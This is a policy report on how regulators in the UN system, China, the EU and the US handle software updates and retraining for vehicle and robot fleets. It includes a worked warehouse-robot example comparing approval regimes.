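*UN Regulation No. 156*, in force since January 22, 2021, is the main international rule on vehicle updates. The United States does not apply it. Before approving a vehicle, an authority checks the maker's *software update management system*, meaning its procedures for preparing, testing, delivering and recording updates. The certificate for this system lasts up to three years, and the authority can withdraw it.

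For every update, the maker then has to assess and record whether:

- it changes anything that an authority relied on when approving the vehicle;
- it adds, alters or switches on a function, so that the old test results may no longer cover the vehicle;
- it affects any other system that the vehicle needs for safe operation.

If an update affects the vehicle's approval, the maker notifies the authority, which can accept the change or require a new test report. The maker must also confirm that each update has passed its own checks and tell the user what it changes. If an installation fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the old version or enter a safe state.

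Approved systems can carry a version identifier that an inspector reads through the car's diagnostic port. The maker has to change the identifier when an update leads to a new or extended approval. If the maker concludes that a retrained steering network does not affect the approval, the identifier can stay the same. Two cars with the same identifier may therefore drive differently, although the maker's register has to list the exact software that the identifier covers.

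The maker first judges whether the approval authority needs to look again at a changed vehicle. This is a weakness for fleet learning because retraining could make a car worse in ways the approval test doesn't measure. If the test checks that a car brakes for a dummy at a few set speeds, a retrained network could pass it and still have become worse at detecting cyclists at dusk.

The EU has introduced the regulation in phases, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority. It has applied since July 2022 to newly approved vehicle types whose makers update approved features after registration, and since July 2024 to newly approved types generally. It has applied since July 2026 to new complete vehicles that receive such updates, and will apply from 2029 to vehicles that several companies build in stages.

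The rule is still changing. The UN's vehicle forum adopted a revised version by 42 votes to none, according to *UN R156* on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. According to a summary on the site, makers will need an identifier for every approval they assess when updating registered vehicles, unless they plan no updates for that system. The site also records that in May 2026 regulators were considering a proposal to let makers obtain separate approvals for the software in new cars and in cars already on the road.

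### China's four kinds of update

China sorts updates by what they change. A notice that took effect on February 25, 2025 covers cars with driver assistance and over-the-air updates. CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*, a law firm's account, lists four cases:

- If the car's main technical parameters stay the same, the maker files the update with the authorities and can then release it.
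- If the parameters change, the maker first needs a product-change permit.
- An update to autonomous driving functions needs a permit under the rules for admitting vehicles to the market.
- If the update removes a defect, the maker has to follow the recall rules and immediately stop making and selling the defective cars.

The user must agree to an update before it is installed. The market regulator reviews filings to stop makers from using ordinary updates to hide defects. The notice sets no penalties, so enforcement depends on older laws.

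A retrained driver-assistance network may need only a filing if none of the listed parameters changes, even if the car then drives very differently. Draft rules described in Yicai Global's *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control* would also bar makers from releasing updates without thorough testing. A mandatory safety standard for combined driver assistance takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Hunan Today's *China Issues Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems* (2026).

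### When a retrained robot becomes a new machine in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, covers warehouse robots and replaces an older directive on January 20, 2027. It excludes cars and many household appliances, so it may not cover every home robot.

The regulation requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a physical or digital change, made after the machine has gone on sale or into use, that meets three conditions:

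1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
3. The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety controls, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

A maker's planned monthly retraining will therefore rarely count as a substantial modification, even if one version is more dangerous than the last. The maker still has to meet the safety requirements, and its original risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended learning. But if a warehouse company retrains the robots itself and the change is a substantial modification, the company legally becomes the manufacturer and takes over the manufacturer's duties.

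Stricter rules apply to machine learning with "self-evolving" behavior that performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping the robot. The maker can't approve such a system alone and must have it assessed by an independent body. These rules would not normally cover a network that only chooses where to grip a package.

The testing company Intertek (2025) pointed out that the regulation does not define "self-evolving". A network that engineers retrain centrally and then freeze does not change by itself on the robot, which suggests that it is not self-evolving. But the fleet as a whole changes with experience, and Intertek argues that the term covers much more than many technologists would assume. Makers of fleet-trained safety systems therefore don't know for certain which procedure they need.

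Other requirements apply more clearly to fleet learning. A learning machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must not change its own settings in ways that could create a hazard. The machine must keep a log of safety-software versions for five years after each upload. If it is self-evolving and works with varying autonomy, it must also keep data on its safety-related decisions for one year.

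### The AI Act's exception for planned changes

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a high-risk system is substantially modified. An unplanned change counts as substantial if it affects the system's compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. For high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale, the Act comes close to approving a plan in advance. It exempts changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation.

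The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to address any feedback loops that remain. For a fleet, this could mean reserving some episodes for rarely used grips or checking that the old network's labels do not carry its blind spots into the new one, though the Act prescribes neither method.

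None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, replaced a flexible delay with fixed start dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties start on December 2, 2027 for standalone systems, such as those used in hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, according to the business federation FEDIL.

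Even then, those duties will not apply directly to most of the fleets in this report. The amendment moved machinery to a part of the Act where the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. Instead, the European Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2, 2028. Cars were already in that part of the Act. The exception for planned changes could still apply directly to a surgical robot, but whether a warehouse robot gets a similar exception depends on what the Commission writes.

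### How medical-device makers get changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves plans of this kind for medical devices. Congress gave it explicit authority in December 2022, and the agency finalized guidance for AI-enabled software two years later. A *predetermined change control plan* has three parts:

1. A description of the changes the maker intends to make, including whether every device will receive the same change or each will adapt to its own site.
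2. A protocol for making them, which covers data collection, retraining, tests with pass marks, and how the update will reach users.
3. An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then release changes that follow the plan without a new application.

One of the FDA's examples is software that monitors intensive-care patients and raises an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still catches as many real emergencies. The maker can release a version that passes the agreed tests. The maker needs a new application to claim that the software can also predict instability before it begins, because the plan did not cover that use. In 2020, the FDA authorized a real product with such a plan, Caption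 Guidance, which helps staff take ultrasound images of the heart.

Stored patient recordings may be enough to test a new version of a monitor, but a plan for updating a robot would also need physical trials or a well-tested simulator. The plan should require every version to be compared with a fixed reference, so that small permitted losses in performance do not add up.

### Releasing updates and recalling defects

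In the United States, vehicle makers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards and can send out updates without prior approval. If a maker determines that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must report the defect to NHTSA, generally within five working days, and repair the vehicles free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall.

A software repair may come long before the recall. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns cars that could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA opened an investigation on May 13, 2024, and soon cited seven such collisions. Waymo had already identified the problem and was working on updates. It later told the agency about nine more collisions, the last on December 11, 2024. None of the 16 collisions injured anyone.

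On November 7, 2024, Waymo released the software that it considers the remedy, and had installed it across the fleet by December 26. In May 2025, its safety board decided to recall the older software "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations". By then, none of the 1,212 affected vehicles was still running the older software, and Waymo had no customers to notify because it owned all the vehicles.

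The recall therefore served mainly as a public record. NHTSA's reply, *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025), said the agency was publishing the information and reminded Waymo that companies may not sell or deploy equipment with a reported defect until they have fixed it. Although there was little left for that ban to prevent, the record lets outsiders see how many vehicles had the fault and how long the fix took, and NHTSA can check it if similar collisions continue. The report leaves the cause blank, so it does not show whether learning from field data produced the fault or helped correct it.

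Under the Chinese notice, by contrast, the recall procedure applies from the start when a maker plans an update to remove a defect. A US recall can also begin after most of the repair is done, as it did with Tesla's rear-camera fault of 2026, although in that case the recall came only weeks later.

US states can act faster through permits. California requires separate permits for testing and deploying driverless cars, and it can restrict or suspend a permit over safety. It suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, in October 2023, and used a similar power to bar Waymo from freeways in November 2026. These permits mainly control where and under what conditions a company operates. A company that retrains its driving software for the same streets does not generally need a new permit.

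### New UN rules for automated driving

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are split into two texts because countries regulate vehicles in different ways.

One is a Global Technical Regulation, which suits countries like the United States where makers certify their own vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it requires a safety management system, tests in simulation and on tracks and roads, a safety case, and monitoring after deployment. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the regulation sets no single performance score that every vehicle must reach. The US has endorsed the rules, but they do not become US law until the government writes them into its own regulations.

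The other text, draft UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, the new rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. However, the official notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from July 30, 2026 to object to Regulation 185, which is adopted unless more than one-fifth do. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. Several governments, including Australia, Canada and China, have already proposed work on amendments to both texts, according to Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

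A safety case suits a changing fleet better than a one-time test, because the company can revise the evidence for each version. For a monthly update, though, a reviewer would need to see which claims the new version affects. Otherwise, the reviewer would mostly be rereading an old argument.

### One warehouse update under three systems

Suppose a maker sells 3,000 mobile picking robots in the EU in spring 2027 and retrains them on recordings from September. With the October version, the robots grip soft packages better and drive faster in empty aisles. This version also contains a retrained network that detects people and stops the robot.

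The table compares the Machinery Regulation with a change plan like the FDA's and a recall law like the one for US vehicles, neither of which currently covers this robot. The comparison assumes that the person detector counts as self-evolving.

| Stage | Machinery Regulation | Change plan | Recall law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first sale | The maker assesses foreseeable hazards, and an independent body assesses the person detector | The maker submits its planned changes, tests and limits, and a regulator approves them | The maker certifies the robot |
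| Before the October release | The maker reviews the risks and asks the independent body about changes that may affect the detector's approval | The maker runs the agreed tests and releases any change that passes | The maker decides which tests to run |
| After the release | The maker ensures that version logs and safety data remain available | The maker monitors the agreed measures | The maker reports any safety defect and repairs it for free |
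| If the warehouse retrains the robots itself | The warehouse may become the manufacturer | The maker's plan does not cover the change | The warehouse may be responsible for what it changed |

The three parts of the update could have different outcomes. Under the Machinery Regulation, the maker can release the better grip without outside approval, but the independent body may need to review a changed person detector again. Under a change plan with a top speed of 1.5 meters per second, the maker could release faster driving below that limit but would need new approval for a version that reached 2 meters per second.

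A change plan also has to be practical to follow every month. The sample sizes for tests before release apply here too. A detector that may miss at most one person in 1,000 needs about 3,000 tests without a miss. Showing that a 95% success rate has fallen by no more than one percentage point takes about 5,900 picks with each version. At ten seconds per pick, that is roughly 16 robot-hours per version, which is manageable, but the same number of four-minute tasks would take nearly 400.

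If the maker sold this robot in the United States, no federal agency would have to approve the update, and NHTSA's recall rules would not apply. The warehouse operator would still have to keep the workplace safe. After an accident, it would have to report a worker's death to OSHA, the workplace-safety agency, within eight hours and a hospital admission within 24 hours.

### Slow approvals and missed regressions

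Strict approval can delay the updates that matter most. Suppose the 3,000 robots have a known fault that causes three accidents a day, and a 30-day review holds up the fix. The wait costs about 90 accidents. Suppose also that one update in 20 introduces a new fault of the same frequency, which would last 30 days, and that the review catches half of these faults. On average, the review then prevents about two accidents per update:

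$$0.05 \times 0.5 \times 3 \times 30 = 2.25.$$

Delaying this urgent fix for review causes far more harm than the review prevents. The same review of a routine update that only makes gripping faster still prevents two accidents, and the delay causes none. The figures are invented, but they suggest that approval should be faster for fixes to known dangers than for improvements in speed or convenience. A maker could abuse a fast route by adding unrelated changes to a safety fix, so the route should cover only the repair. During a review, the operator can often slow the robots or close an aisle without changing the policy.

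Light approval can let faulty updates through. The update that caused Waymo's school-bus fault needed no federal approval, but a reviewer who checked only the new prediction software could have approved it anyway. Advance plans can also miss such faults if their tests cover parts of the system separately.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that the Digital Omnibus leaves AI safeguards for machinery undecided for up to two years. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but those standards cannot create legal protections. EUROGIP responds that the EU has not abandoned the requirements, since the Commission must still add them to the Machinery Regulation.

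Ståhl and Romani describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognize the driver's colleague stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake doesn't engage. The driver has no record that could show why. From January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will require new self-evolving machines to record their safety decisions, but only so that makers can prove compliance when a national authority asks. That rule gives the driver and the workers' safety representative no right to see the record.
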